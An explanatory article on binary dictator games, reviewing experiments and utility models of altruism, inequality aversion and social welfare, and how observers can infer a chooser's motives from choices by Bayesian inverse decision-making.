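# Inferring others' motives from choices in dictator games: how people weigh fairness, generosity and self-interest

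## What is a binary dictator game, and why use it to study motives?

In a binary dictator game, one person picks one of two fixed ways to split money or points with another person. Economists call the person who picks the "dictator", though "chooser" describes the role better. The other person, the recipient, cannot refuse the split or reply. Economists and psychologists use the game to study social preferences, which are how a person values their own outcome, another person's outcome and the gap between the two.

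Suppose a chooser can take 5 points and leave the recipient 1, or take 3 and leave the recipient 3. An observer watches the choice and tries to judge or predict the chooser. If the chooser takes the even split, they give up 2 points. A purely selfish person would do that only by mistake, so something else probably mattered, perhaps the recipient's gain or discomfort at being 4 points ahead. The observer cannot tell which. If the chooser takes the 5, the observer learns even less, because that choice fits both a person who cares nothing for the recipient and a fairly generous person who would happily give up 1 point to give the recipient 3, but would not give up 2 points to give them 2.

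Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, argue that no simpler social choice would avoid this problem, because any decision that involves a second person's payoff also involves the gap between the two people's payoffs and the overall size of the stakes. These considerations are mixed together in any single choice. Many choices with different payoffs let us start to tell the motives apart, which is the main reason to use the two-option game.

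### Where the game came from

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986), in *Fairness and the Assumptions of Economics*, ran the first dictator experiment, which was binary. They asked 161 students in a psychology class at Cornell University to share 20 dollars with an anonymous classmate. Each student could keep 18 dollars and leave 2, or split the money 10 and 10. The recipient could not reject the division, and the experimenters took care to keep the payments private. Of the students, 122 (76%) split the money evenly.

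The experiment had a less well-known second stage. The experimenters told students whom they had not yet paid that they would be matched with two others from the first stage, one who had split the money evenly and one who had kept 18 dollars. Each student could take 5 dollars and give 5 to the even splitter, or take 6 and give 6 to the other one. Some 74% gave up the extra dollar to share with the even splitter. The figure was 88% among students who had split evenly themselves and 31% among those who had kept 18 dollars. So the first dictator experiment already included observers who judged a stranger by one choice and were willing to give up money to act on that judgment. The design doesn't show whether they wanted to reward one student or punish the other, since a single move did both.

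Most later work copied a different version, from *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments* (Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues, 1994). Choosers divided 5 or 10 dollars as they liked. They sat in one room and recipients in another, and each chooser played once. *Dictator game giving* (Bolton, Katok and Zwick, 1998) reports that in the 1994 study's 10-dollar game with real payment, 79% of choosers gave something, 20% gave half, and the most common gift was 3 dollars.

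Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, pooled more than a hundred experiments and found that choosers gave away about 28% of the money on average, with 64% giving something. Flage (2024), in *Taking games*, reports a similar pooled estimate of 27.5%. Few people give close to the average, however. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, note that gifts tend to cluster at nothing and exactly half. The peak at 3 dollars that Forsythe and colleagues saw is not the usual pattern.

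### Why the recipient has no say

The dictator game grew out of the ultimatum game, in which the recipient can reject the offer and leave both players with nothing. Ultimatum offers look generous, with an average of about 40% of the money, but most recipients turn down offers of a fifth or less, according to *Social preferences across different populations*, a meta-analysis of both games.

A selfish person would also make a decent offer under those rules. Kahneman and colleagues also ran an ultimatum experiment over $10 and asked students for the smallest amount they would accept. The class averages ranged from $2.00 to $2.59. A proposer who cared only about money and guessed these amounts roughly right would have offered a few dollars to avoid rejection, so an observer could not have told from the offer whether the motive was prudence or kindness.

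In the dictator game, the recipient cannot reject the split, so the chooser has no need to give more to avoid rejection. Forsythe and colleagues compared this game with the ultimatum game to test whether fairness alone explains ultimatum offers. When real money was at stake, choosers gave significantly less in the dictator game than proposers offered in the ultimatum game, so fairness could not be the whole explanation. *Social preferences across different populations* combined 96 observations of the ultimatum game with 144 of the dictator game, and the difference between the games depended on where the experimenters ran them. The evidence for any difference was weaker in less developed countries. It is therefore too simple to subtract one average from the other and attribute about 12 of the 40 percentage points in ultimatum offers to fear of rejection.

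The standard dictator game also removes other strategic reasons. The players are anonymous and meet once, so a chooser cannot earn a favour in return or build a reputation with the recipient. Changing either condition weakens this protection. Stanley and colleagues, for example, had participants meet identifiable partners over several rounds and switch between choosing and predicting, which gave partners at least some chance to repay one another. A chooser may also want to impress the experimenter. Bolton and colleagues hid each person's choice from the experimenter and found no drop in giving, although an earlier team had found a large one.

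### Two options instead of a sum to divide

Cutting the choice down to two options changes what people do. Bolton and colleagues asked people to divide 10 dollars. Some choosers had six possible splits, and about 56% of them left the other person nothing. Others could only keep everything or split evenly, and 26 of those 28 choosers (about 93%) kept everything.

Their explanation, the "I'm-no-saint" hypothesis, is that people who must give either less than they would like or more usually give less. Someone who would freely give 3 dollars out of 10, but can give only 0 or 5, will therefore usually give 0. Bolton and colleagues then narrowed the gap between the options, so that choosers could give either 4 dollars or 5. Choosing the even split now cost only one dollar, but they still found no sign that more people chose it. An observer who sees someone keep everything in a two-option game should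 therefore be slow to conclude that this person never gives.

In that experiment 7% split evenly, compared with 76% at Cornell. Both groups chose between an even split and a very uneven one, but the uneven split at Cornell was milder because it left the recipient 2 dollars, which if anything should have made it easier to choose. Bolton and colleagues mention that each Cornell student had only about a 1 in 20 chance that the choice would count for real money. This may matter, since there is some evidence that paying people at random changes what they do. The instructions also differed. Neither figure is the rate at which people are fair. The averages from the many-option game don't settle that rate either, and *Social preferences across different populations* left out any experiment with fewer than eight possible gifts because having so few options constrains the chooser.

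The argument for the two-option game, despite these drawbacks, is that the experimenter can set all four numbers freely. When a chooser divides a fixed sum, they lose every point they give away, and until the split is equal, each point given also narrows the gap by 2. Helping the recipient and reducing inequality are then the same act. Stanley and colleagues criticise the standard game for this, and the same problem affects the example of 5 and 1 against 3 and 3, where both options add up to 6.

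Offering the chooser either 3 points each, or 3 for themselves and 5 for the recipient, removes the overlap. The chooser gets 3 points either way, so someone who likes the recipient to do well takes the second option, while someone who dislikes gaps takes the first. Stanley and colleagues extended this idea by drawing each of the four payoffs at random from the whole numbers 1 to 5, which gives 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 possible games. Each choice is only a yes or a no, so the method needs many of them, but they cover a much wider range of trade-offs than dividing a fixed sum can.

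### Measuring, predicting and judging

Studies of these games do three different jobs, and the literature often mixes them up.

One use of a binary dictator game is to measure a chooser's preferences. A researcher collects many choices from the same person and estimates how much weight that person puts on their own payoff, the recipient's payoff and the gap between the two. Stanley and colleagues warn that if the formula behind the estimate has no term for concern about the recipient's gain, that concern will show up as dislike of inequality. This can happen even when the estimate is stable.

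Asking observers to predict a chooser's next choice is useful because their predictions can be checked, but observers can predict correctly while being wrong about the motive. Suppose two observers have seen a chooser split a fixed sum evenly several times. One thinks the chooser is generous, and the other thinks the chooser dislikes unequal payoffs. Both will predict more even splits, and both may be right every time. They will disagree only when the chooser faces a choice such as 3 for each person or 3 for the chooser and 5 for the other person.

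Judging a motive means saying why the chooser made the choice. With human choosers, nobody can look up the true reason to check the judgment. Researchers instead ask for ratings or watch how observers treat the chooser afterwards, as Kahneman and colleagues did in their second stage. Those students clearly held a view about the classmate who kept 18 dollars, but nobody asked them what they thought the motive was or what they expected that classmate to do next.

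Confusing these jobs leads to mistakes. Researchers have often inferred people's beliefs about others from those people's own choices, but the choices also reflect what the people want, and the two are hard to separate afterwards. Stanley and colleagues instead asked participants to predict their partner's choice before seeing it. This measures belief more directly, but only belief about what the partner will do.

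### Utility, softmax, prior and posterior

Most models of these tasks use a utility function, a formula that turns a split into one number for how much the chooser values it. For example, a chooser might count each of their own points as 1 and each of the recipient's points as 0.5. They would then value the split of 5 and 1 at 5 + 0.5 = 5.5, and the split of 3 and 3 at 3 + 1.5 = 4.5. These numbers describe which splits the chooser favours and by how much, though the chooser need not consciously calculate them.

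If people always took the option with the higher utility, this chooser would take the 5 every time. Real people are less consistent. They misread the screen, lose interest or change their minds. Modellers usually allow for this with the softmax rule, which makes the option with the higher utility more likely without making it certain. For two options A and B, the probability of choosing A is

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{U(A)/\tau}}{e^{U(A)/\tau} + e^{U(B)/\tau}}$$

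where U(A) and U(B) are the two utilities, e is the constant 2.718..., and τ (the Greek letter tau) is the temperature, which sets how random the choices are. Let A be the split of 5 and 1, so that the utilities are 5.5 and 4.5. At a temperature of 1, the chooser takes A about 73% of the time. At a temperature of 0.25 the figure is about 98%, close to a fixed habit. At a temperature of 4 it is about 56%, not much better than a coin toss. The preferences are identical in all three cases, and only the consistency differs.

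At a temperature of 1, a person who values a stranger's points at half their own will take the even split about 27% of the time, so one even split gives an observer only weak evidence that the person values the stranger's points more than that. When researchers estimate temperature from an observer's predictions, a high value may mean that the observer thinks the chooser is erratic or that the observer's own answers are. Stanley and colleagues acknowledge that their single temperature mixes the two, because their series of games were too short to separate them.

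The remaining two terms describe the observer's beliefs. The prior is what an observer believes about a chooser before seeing a choice, for instance that most strangers care mainly about themselves but some care a lot about others. The posterior is what the observer believes afterwards. After an even split, the observer shifts some belief towards the kinds of chooser likely to make it, and this posterior becomes the prior for the next choice. When the observer has seen only one or two choices, the prior can matter as much as the evidence. An observer who is almost certain that strangers are selfish may dismiss a single even split as a mistake, while one who expects generosity will take it as confirmation.

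## Which motives can produce the same choice, and how are they told apart?

Observers need some idea of what kinds of chooser are possible before they can update their beliefs about a particular one. Three kinds are enough to show why motives are hard to tell apart. An altruist likes the recipient to get more, an equality-seeker dislikes any gap between the two payoffs, and a competitor wants to be as far ahead of the recipient as possible. The notation (4, 7) means that the chooser gets 4 points and the recipient gets 7.

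Suppose the options are (4, 4) and (4, 7). The altruist picks (4, 7). The equality-seeker and the competitor both pick (4, 4), the first to avoid a gap and the second to avoid falling behind, so an observer cannot tell them apart. If the options are instead (4, 1) and (4, 4), the altruist and the equality-seeker both pick (4, 4), and only the competitor picks (4, 1).

| Chooser | (4, 4) or (4, 7) | (4, 1) or (4, 4) |
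|---|---|---|
| Altruist | (4, 7) | (4, 4) |
| Equality-seeker | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |
| Competitor | (4, 4) | (4, 1) |

No two rows match, so the two choices together separate three motives that neither choice fully separates alone. Purely selfish people make this slightly less reliable, because they get 4 points whatever they choose and could match any row by chance.

Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, report an earlier experiment by Charness and Brit Grosskopf that used games almost identical to these. About 33% of choosers preferred 600 pesetas each to 600 for themselves and 900 for the recipient. About 11% preferred 600 for themselves and 400 for the recipient to 600 each. Charness and Rabin conclude that roughly a third of the people who had refused to let the recipient get ahead were competitors and the rest were equality-seekers. Some of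 the supposed competitors may not have cared how much the recipient got, for the reason just given.

A longer menu can also tell motives apart with a single choice. In another version, 108 choosers received 600 pesetas whatever they chose and could set the recipient's payoff anywhere from 300 to 1,200. About 74% chose the maximum, 10% chose exactly 600 and 8% chose less than 600.

### One weight for the other person's payoff

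The simplest utility function that goes beyond self-interest is

$$U(x, y) = x + a\,y$$

where x is the chooser's payoff, y is the recipient's payoff and a is the altruism weight. A selfish person has a weight of 0 and a spiteful one has a negative weight. Psychologists who study "social value orientation" use nearly the same formula but give the chooser's own payoff a weight as well. Dividing the weight on the other person's payoff by the weight on one's own gives the welfare trade-off ratio, which is just a when the own weight is 1.

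This formula can account for giving in dictator games and, with negative weights, for rejected offers in ultimatum games. But it gets the amounts wrong. Capraro and colleagues describe a calculation by the economist David Levine, who worked out how spiteful people would have to be to reject offers as often as they do. If people were that spiteful, proposers should have offered considerably more than they did.

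The equality-seeker in the table is a more basic problem, because no single weight a fits both of their preferences. Preferring (4, 4) to (4, 7) requires a negative a, while preferring (4, 4) to (4, 1) requires a positive one.

### Disliking the gap

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, replaced the altruism weight with two penalties for inequality. For two people, their formula is

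$$U(x, y) = x - \alpha \max(y - x,\, 0) - \beta \max(x - y,\, 0)$$

The "max" picks the larger of the two numbers in its bracket, so only one penalty applies at a time. The envy parameter α (alpha) applies when the chooser is behind, and the guilt parameter β (beta) when the chooser is ahead. With a β of 0.5, someone who is ahead is equally happy to keep a dollar or give it to the other person. With an α of 4, someone who is behind would give up a dollar to make the richer person lose 1.25 dollars.

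Fehr and Schmidt assumed that envy is at least as strong as guilt, and that β, the weight on guilt, lies between 0 and 1. They thought a β of 1 was implausible because a person with it would throw away a dollar just to shrink their lead. They believed that some people enjoy being ahead, and so have a negative β, but left them out because such people had almost no effect in the games under study.

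In those games, people exploit their bargaining power in competitive markets but share fairly evenly when two of them bargain alone. They contribute little to a common pot but cooperate if they can punish freeloaders, even though punishing costs money. Fehr and Schmidt showed that a population of some selfish people and some who dislike inequality could produce all of these seemingly inconsistent results.

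*ERC* (Ockenfels and Bolton, 2000) covers a similar range of games, including the ultimatum game, the dictator game and the prisoner's dilemma. In its model, people care about their own payoff, x, and their share of the total, x/(x + y), and for a given payoff they are happiest with a share of one half. The splits (4, 1) and (40, 37) both have a gap of 3, so Fehr and Schmidt's formula penalizes them equally. But the chooser's share is 80% in the first split and about 52% in the second, so the second is nearly fair in Ockenfels and Bolton's model.

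The two models also differ in how much they predict people will give. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, each dollar given narrows the gap by 2, so someone dividing 10 dollars gives nothing if β is below 0.5 and exactly half if it is above. That matches the two peaks found in many dictator experiments, but it doesn't explain why someone would give 3 dollars. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that some people's dislike of being ahead doesn't seem to grow linearly with the gap. In Ockenfels and Bolton's model, the penalty grows faster as the share moves away from one half, so someone can prefer giving 3 dollars to any other amount.

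### Why a fixed sum cannot separate altruism from dislike of inequality

Suppose a chooser divides a total of T points and gives away g of them, where g is at most half. The chooser keeps T − g, and the gap between the two people is T − 2g. The altruist's utility is

$$(T - g) + a g = T - (1 - a)\,g$$

and the utility of someone with guilt but no altruism is

$$(T - g) - \beta(T - 2g) = (1 - \beta)T - (1 - 2\beta)\,g$$

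Since T is the same for every option, only the number in front of g affects the choice. The two numbers are equal when a is twice β. An altruist with a weight of 0.5 therefore behaves exactly like a person with no altruism and a guilt parameter of 0.25.

In the choice between (5, 1) and (3, 3), the altruist values the options at 5.5 and 4.5, while the guilty person values them at 4 and 3. Both prefer (5, 1) by one point of utility, so at any given temperature the softmax rule makes them equally likely to choose it. Observing more choices of this kind would therefore not help distinguish the two motives.

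Letting the total vary is not enough either. When the chooser is ahead, Fehr and Schmidt's formula can be rearranged as

$$U(x, y) = (1 - \beta)\,x + \beta\,y$$

which is a weighted sum of the two payoffs, just like the altruist's formula. As long as the chooser is ahead in both options, there is always some altruist who ranks the options in the same order. The experimenter has to include splits that put the recipient ahead, such as (4, 7), because there the altruist still wants the recipient to gain and the equality-seeker no longer does.

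Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, told motives apart by changing the price of giving. They asked 176 economics students to divide tokens that were often worth more to one person than to the other. When each of 40 tokens was worth 3 points to the chooser or 1 to the recipient, choosers passed on 8 tokens on average. When each was worth 1 point to the chooser or 3 to the recipient, they passed on 12.8.

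A utility function can only describe someone whose choices are reasonably consistent, and most people's were. Only 18 of the 176 people ever contradicted themselves, for instance by preferring one split to another in one problem and the reverse in the next, and only three did so badly. In a simulation of people choosing at random, about 78% contradicted themselves.

About 23% of the students kept everything, 14% always made the payoffs equal, and 6% gave each token to whoever would get more from it. To describe the others, Andreoni and Miller used the formula

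$$U(x, y) = \left(w\,x^{r} + (1 - w)\,y^{r}\right)^{1/r}$$

Here w is the weight on the chooser's own payoff, and r controls how much the balance between the payoffs matters. If r is 1, the chooser cares only about the weighted total. As r becomes very negative, the chooser cares almost only about the smaller payoff. Unlike the inequality models, this formula can describe a person who gives more money to an already richer recipient when doing so costs little.

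Some people would destroy money to leave someone else with less, so an account of people's motives cannot ignore envy altogether. Andreoni and Miller tested for this in one session by letting choosers reduce the value of everyone's points. For example, a chooser who stood to get 1 dollar while the recipient got 13 could cut these amounts to 60 cents and 7.80 dollars. They found that 23% of people had preferences of this kind.

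### Two weights, and what no data can separate

Charness and Rabin put most of these motives into one formula by giving the chooser a different weight for the recipient's payoff depending on who is ahead:

$$U(x, y) = \begin{cases} (1 - \rho)\,x + \rho\,y & \text{if the chooser is ahead} \\ (1 - \sigma)\,x + \sigma\,y & \text{if the chooser is behind} \end{cases}$$

The weights are ρ (rho) and σ (sigma). Setting ρ to β and σ to −α gives Fehr and Schmidt's formula exactly. The difference is that Charness and Rabin did not decide the signs in advance, so each motive becomes a range of values:

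- A selfish person has ρ and σ both at 0.
- A competitor has no positive weight on either side, and σ is no higher than ρ.
- An equality-seeker has a positive ρ and a negative σ, so they help a poorer recipient and hold back a richer one.
- A person with what Charness and Rabin call "social-welfare" preferences has two positive weights, with ρ at least as large as σ. They want both people to do well but care more about whoever has less.

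The full version has a third parameter, which lowers both weights when the other person has behaved badly. It doesn't apply in a dictator game, because the recipient does nothing.

It may seem odd that the formula has no separate terms for altruism and for comparison with the other person. The reason is that a straight-line formula often can't tell them apart. Suppose a chooser puts a weight s on their own payoff and a on the recipient's, and also cares about their lead over the recipient, with a weight c:

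$$U = s\,x + a\,y + c\,(x - y) = (s + c)\,x + (a - c)\,y$$

Only the two brackets on the right affect choices. A person with s = 1, a = 0 and c = 0.2 doesn't care about the recipient's payoff itself but likes to be ahead. A person with s = 1.2, a = −0.2 and c = 0 doesn't care about being ahead but dislikes the recipient's gains. These two people make the same choice in every game because this comparison term is symmetric, meaning that one point of lead adds as much as one point of deficit takes away.

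Splitting the comparison into envy and guilt helps because it lets the weight on the recipient's payoff change at the point where the payoffs are equal, which a symmetric term cannot do. The weight is a + β when the chooser is ahead and a − α when the chooser is behind. If someone becomes less generous as soon as the recipient overtakes them, the size of the change gives α + β.

Even so, the split does not recover every parameter. Suppose one chooser has an own weight of 1, an altruism weight of 0.2, an envy parameter of 0.3 and a guilt parameter of 0.1, while another has an own weight of 1.2, no altruism, an envy parameter of 0.1 and a guilt parameter of 0.3. Both value (5, 1) at 4.8 and (3, 5) at 3.4, and they assign equal values to every other allocation too. Their choices therefore cannot show which of them is an altruist with more envy than guilt and which has no altruism and more guilt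 than envy.

A modeller has to break this tie. Fehr and Schmidt do it by setting altruism to zero. Stanley and colleagues, who compare 526 candidate formulas, start from one that raises the payoffs and the gaps to a power. The two choosers above then no longer agree everywhere, unless the power is 1. Stanley and colleagues also estimate the weight on the chooser's own payoff instead of fixing it at 1, because fixing it would hide anyone who puts a negative weight on their own gains. When two studies disagree about whether envy or guilt is stronger, the first thing to check is therefore whether both formulas contain an altruism term.

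### What choosers did

Charness and Rabin tested these motives on students in Barcelona and Berkeley, who knew that one or two of their decisions would count for real money. Seven of the games were two-person dictator games with two options. The table below covers six of them, and the two that offered the same options in different cities share a row. One hundred units were worth about 70 US cents in Barcelona and 1 dollar in Berkeley.

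| Option A | Option B | Number of choosers | Share who took B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (400, 400) | (400, 750) | 26 | 69% |
| (400, 400) | (375, 750) | 48 in Barcelona, 32 in Berkeley | 48% and 50% |
| (700, 200) | (600, 600) | 22 | 73% |
| (600, 300) | (500, 700) | 36 | 33% |
| (200, 800) | (0, 0) | 36 | 0% |

The choice between (400, 400) and (375, 750) is the hardest for the inequality models to explain. A chooser who takes (375, 750) gives up 25 units and ends up 375 behind the other person. Equality-seekers, competitors and selfish people should all refuse, yet about half of the choosers accepted. An altruism weight just above 1/14, or about 0.07, is enough to accept, because the other person gains 350 units. Among those who refused, some disliked falling behind, and others presumably just wanted the 25 units.

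A single altruism weight can't explain people's choices either. Moving from (700, 200) to (600, 600) costs the chooser 100 and gives the recipient 400, and so does moving from (600, 300) to (500, 700). A chooser should therefore make both sacrifices if their altruism weight is above 0.25 and neither if it is below. But 73% of one group made the sacrifice that led to equal payoffs, while only 33% of another made the one that left them behind. The groups were small and came from different cities, but the difference is far too large to put down to chance.

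Fehr and Schmidt's model also has trouble explaining that 33%. If envy is at least as strong as guilt (β) and β is below 1, no parameter values make (500, 700) better than (600, 300). Charness and Rabin still count choosing (500, 700) as compatible with a dislike of inequality, because they allow guilt to be stronger than envy.

In the last game, anyone with an envy parameter above 1/3 should prefer (0, 0) to (200, 800), but nobody chose (0, 0). People often reject splits like this in ultimatum games, which suggests that they do so more to punish a mean offer than to avoid the gap itself. Charness and Rabin are cautious about this interpretation, because even when another player had first made a selfish move that led to the same choice, only 9% to 12% took (0, 0). Their students were therefore reluctant to destroy money even when they had someone to punish.

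Across all seven dictator games, 97% of choices were compatible with social-welfare preferences, 75% with dislike of inequality, 68% with selfishness and 60% with competitiveness. This measure favors motives that often permit both options, because either choice is then compatible with them. A fairer comparison counts, for each motive, only the choices where it permits just one of the two options. Of those choices, 87% matched social-welfare preferences, 64% selfishness, 53% competitiveness and 46% dislike of inequality.

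Charness and Rabin also fitted their formula to all 903 choices that people made in the deciding role, including those that followed another player's move. The negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model predicts the data better, was 593.4 for pure selfishness, 574.5 with a single altruism weight, and 527.7 with separate weights for being ahead and behind. Nearly all of the improvement from separating the weights came from the one that applies when the chooser is ahead, while the weight for being behind was close to zero.

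These results are strong evidence against dislike of inequality as the main motive in simple games, though the percentages could have been different if the researchers had chosen other games. Charness and Rabin also note that Fehr and Schmidt's theory requires only about 40% of people to dislike inequality, which is arguably consistent with these results.

### Caring about the total or about whoever has least

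Someone may give because they want the recipient to have more, or because they don't want points to go to waste. With two people, these motives lead to the same choices. If a person puts a weight of 1 − k on their own payoff x and k on the total x + y, their utility is (1 − k)x + k(x + y), which simplifies to x + ky, the same formula as the altruist's. Engelmann and Strobel (2001), in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, acknowledge that the two motives are almost identical in practice. They see the difference in what the person thinks about, which is people for an altruist and numbers for someone who cares about the total.

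Adding a third person lets researchers separate concern for the total from concern for whoever has least. In one of Engelmann and Strobel's games, the chooser always got 4 German marks, while the other two people got 14 and 5, 11 and 6, or 8 and 7. The chooser was always the poorest, so no choice could help the poorest person. Of 30 students, 60% chose the first split, which had the largest total and put the others furthest ahead, and 33% chose the last, the split that both inequality models predict.

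In another game, the chooser always got 12 marks and the others got 11 and 2, 8 and 3, or 5 and 4. The last split had the smallest total and left the chooser furthest ahead, but it gave the poorest person more than the other splits did, and 53% chose it. Both inequality models predict the first split, which only 27% chose. In their 2004 paper, Engelmann and Strobel concluded that selfishness, concern for the total and concern for the lowest payoff could together account for most of the data. In a two-person game, that combination amounts to Charness and Rabin's social-welfare preferences.

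Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2004), in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, replied that the result depended heavily on the participants being students of economics and business. The concern is reasonable because economics courses teach people to value large totals, and it also applies to Andreoni and Miller's students. It is a weaker objection to Charness and Rabin's results. Most of their Barcelona students studied economics or business, while their Berkeley students came from a wider range of subjects, but almost the same share in each city gave up 25 units to put the recipient ahead.

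### Turning choices into an angle

Psychologists often want one number for each person instead of a set of parameters. The social value orientation slider is a popular way to get it. A person answers six questions, each with nine splits arranged along a line. One question runs from (100, 50) to (50, 100), for example, and another keeps the chooser's payoff at 85 while the recipient's goes from 85 down to 15. The researcher averages what the person kept and what they gave over the six answers. Crosetto, Weisel and Winter (2019) give the formula for the score, which on this scale is

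$$\text{angle} = \arctan\left(\frac{\text{average to other} - 50}{\text{average to self} - 50}\right)$$

The arctangent turns a ratio into an angle. Someone who gives the other person 50 on average scores 0°, and someone who gives as much as they keep, with both averages above 50, scores 45°. Liu, Stivers and colleagues (2024) list the usual cut-offs in *Wherefore art thou competitors?*. People above 22.45° count as prosocial, those below −12.04° as competitors, and those in between as individualists, who care mainly about their own payoff.

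The angle is a good summary of how much someone gives up for others, but different motives can produce the same angle. A perfectly consistent equality-seeker chooses (85, 85) in three of the questions, where the first number is their own payoff and the second is the other person's, and (100, 50), (63, 68) and (75, 75) in the remaining three. Their average payoffs are about 82.2 for themselves and 74.7 for the other person, which gives an angle of 37.5°. Someone who always maximises the total can score anywhere from 37.1° to 52.9°, depending on what they choose in the question where every split has about the same total. A score of 37.5° alone therefore can't show which of the two motives a person has. The slider has nine optional questions to separate them.

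Competitors are also hard to identify, because in four of the six questions the split that puts the chooser furthest ahead is the one that pays the chooser most. Competitors and selfish people therefore give the same answers to those questions. Liu and colleagues compared the slider with an older test in 8,021 people from 31 countries and regions. In the older test, people choose between splits such as (480, 480), (540, 280) and (480, 80), and only a competitor has a reason to pick the last one. The older test classified 13.7% of people as competitors, compared with 2.7% for the slider.

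## How can an observer work back from a choice to a motive?

An observer usually sees only one or a few of a chooser's decisions. Many psychologists think people infer motives from this limited evidence by "inverse decision-making". On this account, the observer assumes a model of how preferences lead to choices and uses it to work back from the choice to the preferences that could have produced it.

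A utility function and the softmax rule together make up the forward model, which gives the chance that a person with known preferences picks each option. Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for updating beliefs, reverses it. For a motive m and an observed choice c,

$$P(m \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid m)\,P(m)}{\sum_{m'} P(c \mid m')\,P(m')}$$

P(m) is the prior and P(m | c) is the posterior. The likelihood, P(c | m), is the chance that someone with that motive would make this choice, which the softmax rule gives. The denominator sums over every motive the observer considers possible and gives the overall chance of seeing the choice. An observer's belief in a motive therefore rises if people with that motive would make the choice more often than the average chooser, and falls if they would make it less often.

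### Four possible choosers

Suppose an observer thinks a chooser must be one of four types, all equally likely at first. Each type puts one weight on their own payoff and another on the recipient's. The weights are (1, 1) for the altruist, (1, 0) for the selfish person, (1, −1) for the competitor and (−1, 0) for the self-denier, who wants to lose points. The temperature is 1.

The chooser could leave both players at 0 points, but instead takes a deal that gives them 4 points and takes 2 from the recipient. For the altruist, the deal is worth 4 − 2 = 2 and leaving things alone is worth 0, so the softmax rule gives a chance of e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88, of taking it. The chances for the other three types are 0.98, 0.998 and 0.02. The four chances add up to 2.88, and because the priors are equal, the observer's belief in each type is that type's chance divided by 2.88.

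Next, the chooser accepts a deal in which they lose 2 points and the recipient gains 4, when they could again have kept (0, 0). The observer repeats the calculation, starting from the first posterior.

| Chooser | Chance of taking (4, −2) | Belief after first choice | Chance of taking (−2, 4) | Belief after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Selfish person | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
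| Competitor | 0.998 | 0.35 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Self-denier | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.02 |

The first choice slightly raises the observer's belief that the chooser is an altruist, from 0.25 to 0.31, even though it looks selfish. An altruist who counts both people's points equally would take 4 points even if someone else lost 2. The choice barely separates the first three types, but it nearly rules out the self-denier. This helps the observer interpret the second choice, because the altruist and the self-denier are equally likely to accept the second deal. An observer who saw only that choice would give each of them a probability of 0.47.

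### The option the chooser turned down

The likelihood depends on what else was available, so the observer can't calculate it without knowing what the chooser turned down. The same split can be evidence for different motives. Suppose the alternative to (4, −2) had been (4, 4) instead of (0, 0), and the chooser still took (4, −2). The chooser would gain nothing by this, and the recipient would end up with 6 fewer points. The observer's belief that the chooser is an altruist would drop to about 0.001. The competitor would get 0.50 and the other two types 0.25 each, because those two are indifferent between the options. If (4, −2) had been the only option, all four types would have taken it with certainty, and the observer would have learned nothing about the chooser's motive.

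The answer also depends on what the observer assumes. If the observer assumes a temperature of 4, the same two deals give the altruist a probability of only 0.40 instead of 0.85. An observer who started with probabilities of 0.8 for the selfish person, 0.1 for the altruist and 0.05 for each of the other two would still think the chooser was more likely to be selfish (0.54) than altruistic (0.45).

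Leaving out a motive can mislead the observer more than a poor prior. Someone who strongly dislikes inequality would turn down both deals and keep (0, 0). None of the four types fits that person, but the probabilities of the four types must still sum to 1, and the self-denier's comes out at 0.78 under Bayes' rule. The observer would then be fairly confident that someone who wanted equal payoffs was trying to lose points. Bayes' rule also works with a continuous range of weights instead of four types, but that alone would not prevent this mistake.

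### A test with candy and electric shocks

All of this describes what an observer could do. Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The Child as Econometrician*, found that a model of this kind matched children's inferences about what other people like, though they tested it on only 11 observed choices. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) ran a much larger test in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*.

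Researchers gave 85 students at Carnegie Mellon University 47 cards, each showing a choice that someone had supposedly made. Each card had between one and five options, with up to five different items spread among them, and the chosen option always contained an item called X. For 43 of the students, the items were pieces of candy and the options were bags. For the other 42, the items were electric shocks to different parts of the body. The students ranked the cards from the weakest to the strongest evidence that the person liked X or, with shocks, could tolerate it.

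When people chose between candies, the strongest evidence that a person liked candy X came from someone who took X alone and turned down a bag of four other candies. Choosing a bag with X and three other candies over a bag with just one candy gave very little evidence, since nearly anyone would prefer four candies to one.

The model added up the utilities of the items in each option, then applied the softmax rule and Bayes' rule. It began with the same prior for every item, centred on a positive value for candies and a negative one for shocks. Jern and colleagues did not adjust it to fit the students' answers, but they had to choose how to turn a posterior into a ranking, so they compared four methods. The table shows how closely each matched the students' average ranking, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

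| What the model ranked the cards by | Candy | Shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Average inferred utility of X | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Chance that X has the highest utility | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Likelihood of the choice if X has the highest utility | −0.51 | −0.28 |
| How unlikely the choice was overall | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The first two rankings use the whole of Bayes' rule, and the last two each use only one part of it. Likelihood alone does badly because it leaves out other explanations for the choice. A person whose favourite is X is more likely to pick it from two candies than from three, so likelihood alone ranks the choice from two as better evidence, when the choice from three is better. Surprise alone does better but still gets some cases seriously wrong. If there are four bags and all contain X, any particular pick has only about a 1 in 4 chance, yet it reveals nothing about whether the person likes X.

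The students departed from the full model in one clear way, by ranking cards with a single option below cards where X was in every option, although neither kind gives any information about X. Perhaps it was more obvious that a person with one option had not made a choice.

A common alternative to the softmax rule, the probit model, did about as well (0.97 for candy and 0.90 for shocks). A rule that made the chance of choosing an option proportional to its utility also did well for candy (0.96), but a version adapted for shocks did worse (0.71). The results therefore support the general idea of working backwards from a choice more strongly than any particular formula for how people choose.

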